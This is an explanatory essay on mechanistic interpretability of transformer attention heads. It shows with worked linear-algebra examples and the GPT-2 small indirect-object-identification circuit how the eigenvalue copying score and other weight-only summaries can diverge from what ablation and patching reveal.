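# When scalar summaries of weight matrices mislead interpretability claims

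## Attention-head weights and how causal tests work

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by working out the computation inside it. It is needed because engineers choose how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In transformer language models, much of this work concerns attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a test bed, has 144 of them. Each head consists mainly of four matrices of numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights, and after that they stay the same whatever text the model processes.

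One head of GPT-2 small has almost 200,000 weights, too many to read by eye, so researchers often compress them into a single number, called a weight-only score. One such score, the copying score, runs from −1 to 1 and is high for a head whose matrices tend to send a token back to itself. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a tutorial for Neel Nanda's interpretability library TransformerLens, computes this score for every head in GPT-2 small and singles out L11H11 (layer 11, head 11, both counted from zero) as a high scorer. The score takes little compute because it doesn't require running the model. But because it isn't based on any actual sentence, it doesn't establish whether L11H11 copies words when GPT-2 small processes text, or whether the model's predictions would suffer without that head.

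### From tokens to logits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. At each position, the model produces a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit of "John" exceeds that of "Mary" by 1.3, the model gives "John" about 3.7 times the probability of "Mary".

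The residual stream is a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2 small it has 768 entries and starts as the token's embedding (a column of the embedding matrix W_E) plus a vector for the position. Each of the 12 layers adds the outputs of its 12 attention heads and then the output of an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U converts the stream into logits. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Since components only add to the stream, researchers can multiply one head's output matrix by a later head's input matrix to see how strongly the two could connect. The composition score is based on such a product.

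The four matrices of a head are W_Q, W_K and W_V, which each take the 768 entries of the stream down to 64, and W_O, which takes 64 back up to 768. Write x_i for the stream at position i. The head produces its output there in four steps:

1. For every position j up to and including i, it computes an attention score, x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j. GPT-2 also divides this by 8, the square root of the head width.
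2. A softmax over these scores gives attention weights A_ij, which sum to 1.
3. The head computes a value vector W_V x_j for each position and averages these vectors, using the attention weights.
4. It multiplies the average by W_O and adds the result to the stream at position i.

Combining the last two steps gives an output of Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j. W_Q and W_K act only through their product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, called the QK matrix, which determines where the head attends. W_V and W_O act only through W_OV = W_O W_V, called the OV matrix, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a given position. The formulas here treat vectors as columns, so the matrix that acts first is on the right. TransformerLens uses row vectors and writes the same operation as W_OV = W_V W_O. Its OV matrix is the transpose of the one here, so it has the same eigenvalues and singular values, but the input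 and output directions are swapped.

Elhage and colleagues express the OV matrix in terms of tokens by multiplying it by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other. The result, W_U W_OV W_E, is the full OV circuit. It has one column for each token the head might attend to and one row for each token the model might predict, or about 2.5 billion entries. Each entry gives the effect on the row token's logit when the head attends fully to the column token.

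Elhage and colleagues defend studying the OV matrix separately from the attention pattern with a thought experiment. They imagine running the model once, recording where every head attends, then running it again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, and the OV matrices describe that function.

The argument applies directly to the models they studied, which had at most two layers and no MLPs, if we ignore layer normalization (a rescaling of the stream before each layer reads it), as they did. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with MLPs. By layer 9 or 10, the stream at the position of "Mary" holds a lot besides the embedding of "Mary", so the full OV circuit of a late head describes how the head would respond to the embedding alone, which it never receives.

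A head's attention weights have to sum to 1, so it can't switch off. When nothing in the text matches what its QK matrix selects for, the head typically puts its attention on the first token, where, as Elhage and colleagues note, the value vector tends to be small. A head may do this for most of a text, and its OV matrix is the same whether or not it does.

### Five terms from linear algebra

Nearly every weight-only score comes from a handful of standard quantities, and a vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show them. Suppose the tokens are "cat" and "dog" and some head has this full OV circuit:

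```
M =  | 3   0 |
     | 4   5 |
```

The left column shows the effect of full attention to "cat", which adds 3 to the logit of "cat" and 4 to the logit of "dog". Full attention to "dog" adds 0 to the logit of "cat" and 5 to the logit of "dog".

An eigenvector of M is an input that M stretches or flips without otherwise changing its direction, and the eigenvalue is the factor. The input (0, 1) comes out as (0, 5), so 5 is an eigenvalue. The input (1, −2) comes out as (3, −6), so 3 is the other. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, 3 + 5 = 8, and it always equals the sum of the eigenvalues. In a full OV circuit the diagonal holds each token's effect on its own logit, which is why eigenvalues have something to do with copying. They don't settle the matter, though. Both eigenvalues of M are positive, and still attention to "cat" favours "dog" over "cat". (Real weight matrices usually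 have some complex eigenvalues as well, which go with rotation.)

Singular values measure how far a matrix stretches inputs, regardless of the output's direction. Among all inputs of length 1, M stretches the one along (1, 1) the most, to a length of √45, or about 6.7. It stretches the perpendicular input, along (1, −1), to a length of √5, or about 2.2. These two lengths are the singular values of M. The singular value decomposition writes M as a sum of two pieces, called singular components, one for each singular value. Each component has a single input direction and a single output direction.

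The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of the matrix. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here √(9 + 16 + 25) = √50, and also the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, √(45 + 5). Flipping the sign of every entry in M would make the head do the opposite, pushing down every logit it used to raise. The eigenvalues would become −3 and −5, but the singular values and the Frobenius norm would not change. A score built only on norms therefore can't distinguish a head that promotes a token from one that suppresses it.

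The rank of a matrix is its number of non-zero singular values. M has rank 2, but if the 5 were a 0, the rank would drop to 1 and every output would be a multiple of (3, 4). The OV matrix of a GPT-2 small head is 768 by 768, but its rank is at most 64 because everything the head moves passes through a value vector of 64 numbers. The full OV circuit has billions of entries but at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues, which a computer can quickly get from a 64-by-64 matrix. This speed is a large part of why weight-only scores caught on.

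### Intervening on a running model

Researchers test whether a head matters for a behaviour by changing its output while the model runs and measuring how the predictions change. Much of this work uses indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built such sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, and traced how GPT-2 small handles them. Across 100,000 examples, the model ranked the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. These figures compare only the two names, but when all tokens are considered, the correct name's average probability was 49%.

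Researchers still use the IOI task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy in its own run and studies the errors. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, judge a new weight-only measure by how clearly it reproduces the known head-to-head interactions from IOI.

Ablation is the simplest intervention. Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. When the TransformerLens notebook does this to L0H8 on one sentence about language processing, the model's loss (the average negative log probability it assigns to the correct next token) rises from 4.00 to 5.45. That is a large effect for one head out of 144, and it establishes that something in L0H8's output matters for that sentence, but it doesn't identify what. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*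 (2026) explains that an ablation has to zero the head's values before W_O mixes the heads of a layer together, because afterwards no slice of the layer's output belongs to one head.

Zero is also an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on a head's average output as a sort of constant, so removing it can do damage unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation and switched to mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set. Their reference sentences used the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice, and they averaged within each template to keep the grammar constant. The average keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that the head outputs a name at this point, but not which name it was. Mean ablation is therefore a narrower test than zero ablation, because it only measures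 whether the behaviour depends on the part of the head's output that varies across the reference set.

The size of a drop after ablation means little without a comparison. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) mean-ablates groups of heads, including the five strongest induction heads of GPT-2 small, and compares each result with ablations of random groups matched by size or layer.

Activation patching replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. In the clean run, the model gets a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the activations. The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt, but with one component's activation copied from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris",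 that component carried information that mattered to the answer.

The usual measure is the logit difference between the two answers, rescaled so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean one. In the TransformerLens notebook's IOI example, the clean prompt gives a difference of 4.28 and the corrupted prompt −2.74, so a patch that brings it up to 0.77 restores half the performance. Patching the residual stream at every layer and position in the same notebook shows that the information about which name occurs twice stays at the second mention of that name until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the end of the sentence.

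Patching works in either direction, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions are not symmetric. Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain it.

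Suppose two heads feed a third, and the third needs input from only one of them. Noising one head changes nothing because the other still works, while denoising either one restores the answer. If the third head needs both inputs, noising either head breaks the answer, and denoising only one doesn't restore it. These tests detect only components that handle the difference between the two prompts, so patching between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum won't reveal a head that responds to landmarks in general. The results also apply only to prompts like those in the test.

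Changing a head's output normally affects everything downstream, so an effect on the logits may run through any number of later heads. Path patching isolates one route. To measure the direct effect of a head on a receiver (the final logits, say, or the queries of another head), Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on its counterpart with three random names, saving every head's output.
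2. Run the IOI sentence again with all heads held at their saved outputs, except the head in question, which takes its output from the random-name sentence. MLPs and layer normalization respond freely.
3. Note what the receiver would now take in.
4. Run the IOI sentence one last time, overwrite only the receiver's input with that value, and let everything after it respond.

With the logits as receiver, patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 sharply reduced the logit difference, while patching L10H7 or L11H10 increased it. When Zhang and Nanda used the less precise method of patching whole head outputs and measured the logit difference, they detected only one of the first three heads.

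Direct logit attribution measures what a head pushes towards directly, without intervening on the model. The researcher takes the vector that the head wrote on a given input and multiplies it by W_U to get its contribution to each token's logit, which Elhage and colleagues call the logit effect. This leaves out whatever later layers do with the head's output. Wang and colleagues plotted this quantity against attention over 500 samples for L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, and found that the more a head attended to a name, the further it pushed towards that name, with a correlation above 0.81. The final layer normalization in GPT-2 small rescales the residual stream, so these products give the direction of the push more reliably than its exact size.

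### The heads behind indirect object identification

Working back from the logits in this way, Wang and colleagues arrived at 26 heads in seven classes. With "John" as the repeated name:

- Previous-token heads (L2H2, L4H11) act at the token right after the first "John" and record there that "John" came before it.
- Duplicate-token heads (mainly L0H1 and L3H0) attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition.
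- Induction heads (mainly L5H5 and L6H9) attend from the second "John" to the token after the first one, using the record left by the previous-token heads, and contribute to the same signal.
- S-inhibition heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10; S stands for the subject, "John") carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name movers away from "John".
- Name movers (L9H6, L9H9, L10H0) attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and raise her logit.
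- Backup name movers (eight heads in layers 9 to 11) mostly take over this job when the regular name movers are missing.
- Negative name movers (L10H7, L11H10) attend to names and lower their logits.

When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the other heads, these 26 kept 87% of the original logit difference. The researchers found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. To their surprise, removing all three known name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. They suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, the random disabling of parts of a network during training, but they leave the cause open.

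An accurate description of what a head generally does can still miss what it does in a particular task. Elhage and colleagues had found that induction heads repeat earlier sequences by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. In IOI, the induction heads' output mainly marks the position of the first "John".

### Three claims about a head

The evidence above bears on three different claims, and it's easy to slide from one to the next.

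- What a matrix would do to an input. Multiplication settles this, for the input in question. M raises "dog" by 4 in response to "cat", whether or not any sentence ever leads the head to attend to "cat".
- What the head does on real text. This also depends on where the head attends and on what the stream contains there, so somebody has to run the model and record attention patterns and outputs.
- What the model's behaviour depends on. A head may write something quite definite that later layers ignore, or that another head would supply anyway. Only an intervention such as ablation or patching bears on this.

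A claim about a weight matrix can be true even when the corresponding claim about the head is false. *An induction head in disguise* examines a model with six layers of four heads, trained to predict Nietzsche's writings one character at a time. The head B5H0 has a copying score of 0.615, and the next-highest score is 0.35. Its full OV circuit also appears to contain half of a rule for brackets, since attention to "(" raises the logit of ")". On the handful of hand-written prompts in the post, however, the head attends to the most recent bracket, whether or not that bracket still needs closing. Given "A (B (C) D", it puts more attention on the bracket that is already closed than on the open one. Elsewhere it mostly behaves like an induction head. The post includes no ablation, so whether the model's predictions depend on B5H0 remains unknown.

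Published papers also sometimes conflate these claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though the papers often used ablation effects and similar measures as causal support. They want authors to state whether a claim is causal and what would follow if its assumptions failed. That seems right, and it matters even more for weight-only scores, which involve no intervention.

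L11H11's high copying score is evidence about its matrix. The IOI task requires the model to copy a name from earlier in the sentence, and L11H11 isn't among the 26 heads. This is some evidence that GPT-2 small doesn't need L11H11 for such sentences, but it doesn't show what the head does on the rest of the text that the model was trained to predict.

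## The eigenvalue copying score in small transformers

Elhage and colleagues devised the copying score for their small models without MLPs. In a one-layer model of this kind, the full OV circuit describes exactly how a head changes the logits when it attends to a token, apart from the rescaling by layer normalization. The OV circuit reads only token embeddings, because these models feed position only into the queries and keys, and the head's output goes straight to the unembedding. A score computed from the OV circuit should therefore be at least as reliable in these one-layer models as in any other model.

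When they searched these circuits for their largest entries, they found that most heads in one-layer models devote much of their capacity to copying. Attending to a token raises that token's logit and, to a lesser extent, those of similar tokens. Nobody can read a whole OV circuit, so they looked for a number they could use to detect copying automatically.

### From eigenvalues to a score

Copying maps a vector to itself, and an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue comes close to that. A full OV circuit maps a mix of tokens to a mix of logits over the same vocabulary. If a certain mix is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2, attention to that mix raises the logits in the same proportions, doubled. Elhage and colleagues suggest viewing the mix as a set of tokens that raise one another's probability, such as all plural words, or one word in its different capitalizations. Most eigenvectors also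 have negative entries, so a more accurate picture is two opposed sets, such as singular and plural words. Attention to a member of one set then tends to raise the logits of that set and lower those of the other. A negative eigenvalue reverses the effect, and a complex one makes the output a different mix from the input.

The copying score adds up the eigenvalues and divides by the sum of their absolute values:

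```
score = (λ1 + λ2 + ... + λn) / (|λ1| + |λ2| + ... + |λn|)
```

Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs, a + bi and a − bi, so their imaginary parts cancel in the numerator. They still increase the denominator, where each member of the pair contributes √(a² + b²), so rotation pulls the score towards zero.

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained models small enough that we can check the arithmetic by hand. The task is a symbolic version of IOI with a vocabulary of eight tokens, six of them names. Adhikari also applied the copying score formula to QK circuits. One head's QK circuit has three sizeable eigenvalues, about −5.2 and 2.3 ± 1.6i. Their sum is −0.6 and their absolute values sum to 10.8, which gives a score of −0.06. Adhikari reads this as roughly neutral attention, but very different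 matrices can score near zero. Here one strongly negative eigenvalue offsets the positive real parts of a complex pair, and a matrix that only rotates vectors by a quarter turn would also score zero.

The score also depends on the size of the eigenvalues, although later papers often describe it as a count. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls it the number of positive real eigenvalues, and Adhikari calls it the fraction that are positive. If the eigenvalues are 10, −1, −1 and −1, only a quarter are positive, but the score is 7/13, or about 0.54, because the one large eigenvalue outweighs the three small ones.

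To judge whether a score is high, we need to know what an untrained head would get. If the entries of a matrix are independent draws from a normal distribution (a Ginibre matrix), positive and negative eigenvalues are equally likely and many are complex, so the score should be near zero. This result doesn't strictly apply to an OV circuit, which is a product of several matrices, so Elhage and colleagues looked at the OV circuits of their own models at random initialization and found a similar distribution of eigenvalues.

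After training, the picture was very different. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, they judged from the scores that 10 were "significantly copying". They compared this with three other ways of looking at the same matrices:

- They read through the largest entries of the expanded weights, which gave the same impression.
- They looked at the diagonal and found that it leaned strongly positive.
- They asked how often a token raises its own logit more than any other, or at least puts itself among the few that it raises most. This also pointed to copying.

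The diagonal is a weaker check than it seems, because the numerator of the score is the sum of the eigenvalues, which equals the sum of the diagonal entries. A head with a positive score must therefore have a positive average diagonal entry. More importantly, all three checks use only the weights. They support the claim that these are copying matrices, which in a one-layer model also describes what the heads write when they attend. But the paper doesn't test how much worse the model's predictions get when any of the ten heads is removed.

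### Computing the score from a 64-by-64 matrix

Finding the eigenvalues of the full OV circuit directly would be very slow, because the matrix has 50,257 rows and columns. But the circuit is a product AB, where A = W_U W_O is 50,257 by 64 and B = W_V W_E is 64 by 50,257. The reverse product BA is only 64 by 64 and has the same non-zero eigenvalues as AB, so it is enough to find the eigenvalues of BA.

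The documentation of TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix* gives a one-line proof that AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If BAv = kv with k nonzero, multiplying both sides by A gives AB(Av) = k(Av). Av can't be zero, because then BAv would be zero too, so Av is an eigenvector of AB with eigenvalue k. The same argument works in the other direction.

For a tiny example, let A be the column (3, 4) and B the row (1, 0):

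```
AB =  | 3   0 |        BA = 1×3 + 0×4 = 3
      | 4   0 |
```

The eigenvalues of AB are 3 and 0, and the single entry of BA is 3. But the Frobenius norm is 5 for AB and 3 for BA, so replacing AB with BA can change norms and singular values. Elhage and colleagues once mistakenly made this swap when computing a norm, and had to correct their diagram of how heads in different layers connect.

With this method, the size of the eigenvalue problem depends on the width of a head, not on the vocabulary or the residual stream, and TransformerLens computes the scores of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small in a few seconds. *ReDeEP* (2024), a paper on detecting hallucinations in models that answer from retrieved documents, nevertheless rejects the eigenvalue method as too computationally demanding for models with large hidden sizes. It instead estimates the share of positive eigenvalues from the trace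 and refines the estimate with a theorem that bounds where eigenvalues can lie. But the trace is only the numerator of the score. It doubles when the weights double, and its sign doesn't show whether positive or negative eigenvalues are more common. For example, the eigenvalues 10, −1, −1 and −1 give a trace of +7.

The score has two versions, and people don't always say which they mean. TransformerLens computes it first from W_OV alone, the version on which L11H11 stood out, and then from the full OV circuit. Across the heads of GPT-2 small, the two correlate highly but not perfectly, and the notebook leaves some odd outliers unexplained. The non-zero eigenvalues of the full circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, are also those of W_OV W_E W_U, so the versions would agree exactly if W_E W_U were a positive multiple of the identity. In a real model, they can differ because W_E W_U stretches some directions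 more than others.

### Induction heads and the first ablations

Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to test their explanation of induction heads in a two-layer model. An induction head's OV circuit does the copying. Its QK circuit finds the token to copy by comparing the current token with the token that a previous-token head in the first layer has recorded at each position. Like the OV circuit, this comparison can be written as a token-by-token matrix, and positive eigenvalues mean that tokens tend to match themselves.

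"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" plots every attention head by two scores, one for copying and one for matching. All the induction heads are in the extreme corner where both scores are high.

They worry that this is circular, because they first noticed these heads for their unusually strong connection to the previous-token head. They answer that a strong connection needn't have positive eigenvalues, and that selecting the heads this way didn't force their OV circuits to have them either. This seems right as far as it goes.

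Running the model gives better evidence. On a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, the same heads attended to the tokens that induction would pick out. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help on such a sequence, so here the weights and the observed behaviour support each other.

The paper does include an ablation, but it removes whole classes of paths through the model. A normal run first saves every attention pattern. A second run forces those patterns and replaces every head's output with zeros, which leaves only the direct path from embedding to unembedding. In each later run, the heads compute their outputs as usual, but the outputs saved from the previous run are added to the residual stream in their place. The third run therefore adds paths through one head, and the fourth adds paths through two. The drop in loss from one run to the next measures the contribution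 of the added paths. Paths through the OV matrices of two heads in a row contributed little, and among paths through a single head, those in the second layer mattered most. This result justified concentrating on the second layer, where the induction heads are, but the ablation can't separate the effects of individual heads.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, filled in much of what was missing. They first built a copying measure that requires running the model:

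1. Feed in 25 random tokens, leaving out the most common and the rarest.
2. Convert the head's output into its direct effect on each logit, subtract the mean, and set negative values to zero.
3. Compute how much of the remaining increase goes to the attended token, compared with all the tokens in the sample.
4. Average over ten such sequences and rescale the result to run from −1 to 1.

In small attention-only models, this measure "correlates well" with the eigenvalue score, though the paper shows this in a plot and gives no coefficient. The plot is good evidence that the score predicts what heads write on random tokens. But random tokens are very different from ordinary text, and heads attend differently on ordinary text.

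They then removed heads one at a time. In the version they mainly report, they saved the attention patterns from a normal run, then ran the model again with those patterns fixed and one head's output set to zero. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. Almost all of the in-context learning in small attention-only models appeared to come from induction heads. Removing one of the other heads usually increased it, probably because some tokens can be predicted in more than one way, and a model that has lost one of those ways gains more from the context.

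An intervention confirmed that induction heads matter, but not that a high copying score identifies them. Induction heads are a subset of copying heads. One-layer models have plenty of copying heads but lack the large improvement in in-context learning that comes with a second layer. Induction heads differ from other copying heads in where they attend, which the copying score doesn't measure.

Olsson and colleagues dropped the eigenvalue test for larger models. They found that MLPs made the weights much more complicated to analyze, and instead defined induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens.

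### Positive eigenvalues without copying

Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens when the head attends to them. Two tokens are enough to construct a case. As before, the columns stand for attention to "cat" and to "dog", and the rows for the effects on their logits:

```
M =  | −1   2 |
     | −3   4 |
```

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2 (they sum to the trace, 3, and multiply to the determinant, 2), so the copying score is 1, the highest possible. Yet attention to "cat" lowers the logit of "cat" by 1.

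How much this matters depends on which tokens the head attends to. The score counts every token in the vocabulary once, however rare. If the head attends to the two words equally often, the average effect on the attended word's own logit is (−1 + 4)/2 = 1.5. If 90% of the attended tokens are "cat", the average is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 4 = −0.5.

There is a complication, because a lower logit doesn't always mean a lower probability. Adding the same number to every logit has no effect on the softmax, which is why Olsson and colleagues subtract the mean in their measure. In M, attention to "cat" lowers "cat" by 1 but "dog" by 3, so "cat" ends up 2 ahead of where it was relative to "dog". In a vocabulary of two, M copies both words after all. To get a head that really suppresses "cat", transpose the matrix:

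```
N =  | −1  −3 |
     |  2   4 |
```

With N, attention to "cat" lowers "cat" by 1 and raises "dog" by 2, which cuts the odds of "cat" against "dog" to about a twentieth of what they were. Attention to "dog" still raises "dog" by 7 relative to "cat". If 90% of attention is on "cat", the attended word falls by 2 on average relative to the other word. But N has the same eigenvalues, diagonal and score as M. Subtracting the mean from each column first doesn't distinguish them, since both matrices then have eigenvalues 2 and 0.

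The eigenvectors of N show how this happens. They are (3, −2), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 2, and they are only about 11 degrees apart. The vector for "cat" alone, (1, 0), equals the first eigenvector minus twice the second. N leaves the first unchanged and doubles the second, so the subtracted part grows and the result is (3, −2) − 4 × (1, −1) = (−1, 2). If the eigenvectors were perpendicular, each diagonal entry would be a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so positive eigenvalues would guarantee a positive diagonal.

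The score also doesn't depend on the scale of the matrix. If a head's OV circuit is the identity matrix multiplied by 0.001, every eigenvalue is 0.001 and the score is again 1, the same as if the identity were multiplied by 1,000. Yet the head with the smaller matrix would raise a token's logit by at most 0.001, changing its odds by a tenth of a percent. Ranking heads by copying score therefore doesn't rank them by how much they copy.

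The score can also miss copying. GPT-style tokenizers often have a single token for a word with a space in front of it, but split the same word in two when the space is missing. Elhage and colleagues found heads that partly specialize in handling this split. At the fragment "R", such a head attends back to " Ralph" and predicts "alph". Most people would call that copying, but the entry that links " Ralph" to "alph" is off the diagonal and adds nothing to the sum of the eigenvalues. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb forms. They concluded that copying is more complicated than it first appears, and treated the score as strong evidence but not proof.

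### Copying the wrong thing

A matrix that copies every token perfectly may still be useless for a task, as in Adhikari's models. In the model with one layer and one head, the OV circuit gives each name a large positive effect on its own logit and small negative effects on the others. The model still fails because the head attends about equally to both names in the opening clause, so it copies both, and each gets a probability of about 0.5.

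With a second head, the model solves the task completely. Adhikari describes the first head as a copying head because of its OV eigenvalues. Its output lies closest to the sum of the two names' directions, so it promotes the right and wrong answers together. The second head has a mixture of positive real eigenvalues and complex ones with negative real parts. Its output lies closest to the correct name's direction minus the incorrect one's, so it favors the correct name. A search for the head with the cleanest copying eigenvalues would have found the first head, which doesn't distinguish the names.

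The character-level model trained on Nietzsche has MLPs, so its full OV circuits no longer describe exactly what the heads do. Panchal, who trained the model, read individual entries of the OV circuit of B5H0, the top-scoring head, to find out what it copies. Panchal first divided out the lengths of the embedding and unembedding vectors so that characters with long vectors wouldn't dominate.

The quotation mark had the strongest effect on itself, at 0.594. Attention to "(" raised both "(" and ")", the latter by 0.556, while attention to ")" lowered both. The head therefore has a negative diagonal entry, for ")", despite having the highest copying score in the model, as in the two-token example. The pattern also closely resembled grammar, since an opening bracket needs a closing one and a closing bracket makes further brackets less likely. Panchal at first concluded that the head had learned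 the rules for quotation marks and brackets.

Running some sentences through the model contradicted both conclusions. For quotation marks, the head mostly attended to the character that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. When the test sentence changed from "cat" to "dog", the head's attention moved from "a" to "o". The bracket rule failed because the head follows the most recent bracket, open or closed.

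The study used only a handful of prompts, and a few of them didn't fit the induction pattern either. Panchal acknowledges that the checks were only observational and that the new interpretation could fail under stronger tests. One such test would be to ablate B5H0 and compare how much the loss rises on closing brackets and on characters that repeat an earlier sequence. If the head mainly does induction, the loss should rise more on the repeated sequences.

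## Copying and anti-copying heads in GPT-2 small

When Wang and colleagues wanted to check that the name movers in GPT-2 small copy names in general, they used a different test from the eigenvalue score:

1. Run the model on sentences with names up to the end of the first layer, and take the residual stream at the position of each name.
2. Multiply this vector by the head's OV matrix. The result is what the head would write if it put all its attention on that name.
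3. Convert the result into logits with the final layer normalization and the unembedding.
4. Check whether the name itself is among the five tokens with the highest logits.

The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples that pass. For the negative name movers, Wang and colleagues flipped the sign of the OV matrix, so a sample passes if the name is among the five tokens the head pushes down most.

| Heads | Copy score | Effect of path patching on the logit difference |
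|---|---|---|
| Name movers (L9H6, L9H9, L10H0) | above 95% | large drop |
| Negative name movers (L10H7, L11H10) | 98% with the sign flipped | large increase |
| Average head | under 20%, or 12% with the sign flipped | little, for most heads |

This score is almost weight-only, but its first step runs one layer of the model. It improves on the eigenvalue score by testing each name separately. The matrix N in the previous section, which suppresses "cat" and copies "dog", had a perfect eigenvalue score, but in a test like this one it would pass on "dog" and fail on "cat". Like the eigenvalue score, the test doesn't measure how strongly a head copies.

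The agreement between the scores and the path patching is easy to overstate, because Wang and colleagues found these five heads by path patching, computed their copy scores only afterward, and never used the score to search for heads. A low average also doesn't show that high scores are rare. With 144 heads and an average just under 20%, as many as 28 heads could have a perfect score. Path patching established that the output of L9H9 matters for the answer. The copy score adds a description of that output, indicating that it would be the attended name for nearly any name.

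### What to feed a late head

The first step of the test matters more than it seems to, because in GPT-2 small the raw embedding is a poor stand-in for what later heads read. The eigenvalue scores in TransformerLens either feed the raw embedding into every head, including late ones, or leave the tokens out altogether. Wang and colleagues found that the model still did well on IOI after they knocked out any single MLP except the first. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) deleted the raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP added its output. The average loss over 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers seem to get all the information they need about a token's identity from the first MLP.

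McDougall and colleagues therefore replace the raw embedding with an effective embedding, which is the first MLP's output for a single token, computed without attention so that other tokens don't affect it. They suspect the need for this change is related to GPT-2's use of one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. As a result of this sharing, a token's raw embedding in the residual stream also acts as a prediction that the same token comes next, which is usually wrong.

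The two inputs can give very different results. L3H0 is one of the duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit, so its QK matrix should match each token with itself. McDougall and colleagues tested this by giving the head an embedding as the query and ranking every token in the vocabulary as a possible key. The median rank of the matching token was 2 with effective embeddings as keys and about 8,000 with raw embeddings. Judging L3H0 by raw embeddings would therefore suggest that it doesn't match duplicates.

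These ranks are for QK matrices. An OV matrix reads from the same residual stream, so the same worry applies to copying scores, though the size of the change may differ. The effective embedding, which is also a matrix with one column per token, could easily be used in the eigenvalue score too.

The effective embedding is still an approximation, and a worse one for later heads. McDougall and colleagues took the cases where L10H7 helped the model most and, at the tokens it attended to most, projected the head's key input onto the effective embedding. The head's attention to those tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The drop was smaller, 0.06, when they used a better approximation, the state a token reaches by layer 10 if earlier heads can attend only to that token and to the start of the text.

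### Backup heads

The sharpest gap between copying and causal importance is in the backup name movers, which mostly take over when the three regular name movers are gone. Wang and colleagues found them by repeating their path patching after removing the name movers. They kept the eight heads that had an effect above 2% and didn't already belong to another class. In the intact model, these heads are a mixed group:

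- L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 attend and write much as name movers do.
- L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to "Mary" and to the first "John", and write both names.
- L11H2 attends more to the first "John" and writes "John".
- L9H7 attends to the second "John". The paper's main text describes it as copying that name, but the appendix has it writing negatively.

So at least seven of the eight heads write the names they attend to. This evidence comes from running the model, but it is also reasonable evidence that the heads' OV matrices copy names, because what a head writes about an attended token depends on its OV matrix.

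Ablating one of these heads on its own reveals little of this. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tried to find the eight backups by ablating heads one at a time and ranking them by the effect. If we pick one backup and one other head at random, the backup ranks higher only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they instead ranked heads by how much their ablation effect grew after the name movers were removed, the figure rose to 94%. The improvement depends on removing the name movers, since the figure was about 40% when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage.

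In Gong and colleagues' runs, the logit difference started at 2.57, and removing the three name movers lowered it only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This makes it fairly clear that the backups' response helps keep the answer intact. Layer normalization could explain some of the response, because it rescales everything downstream when a large output disappears, but with the normalization frozen, the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects.

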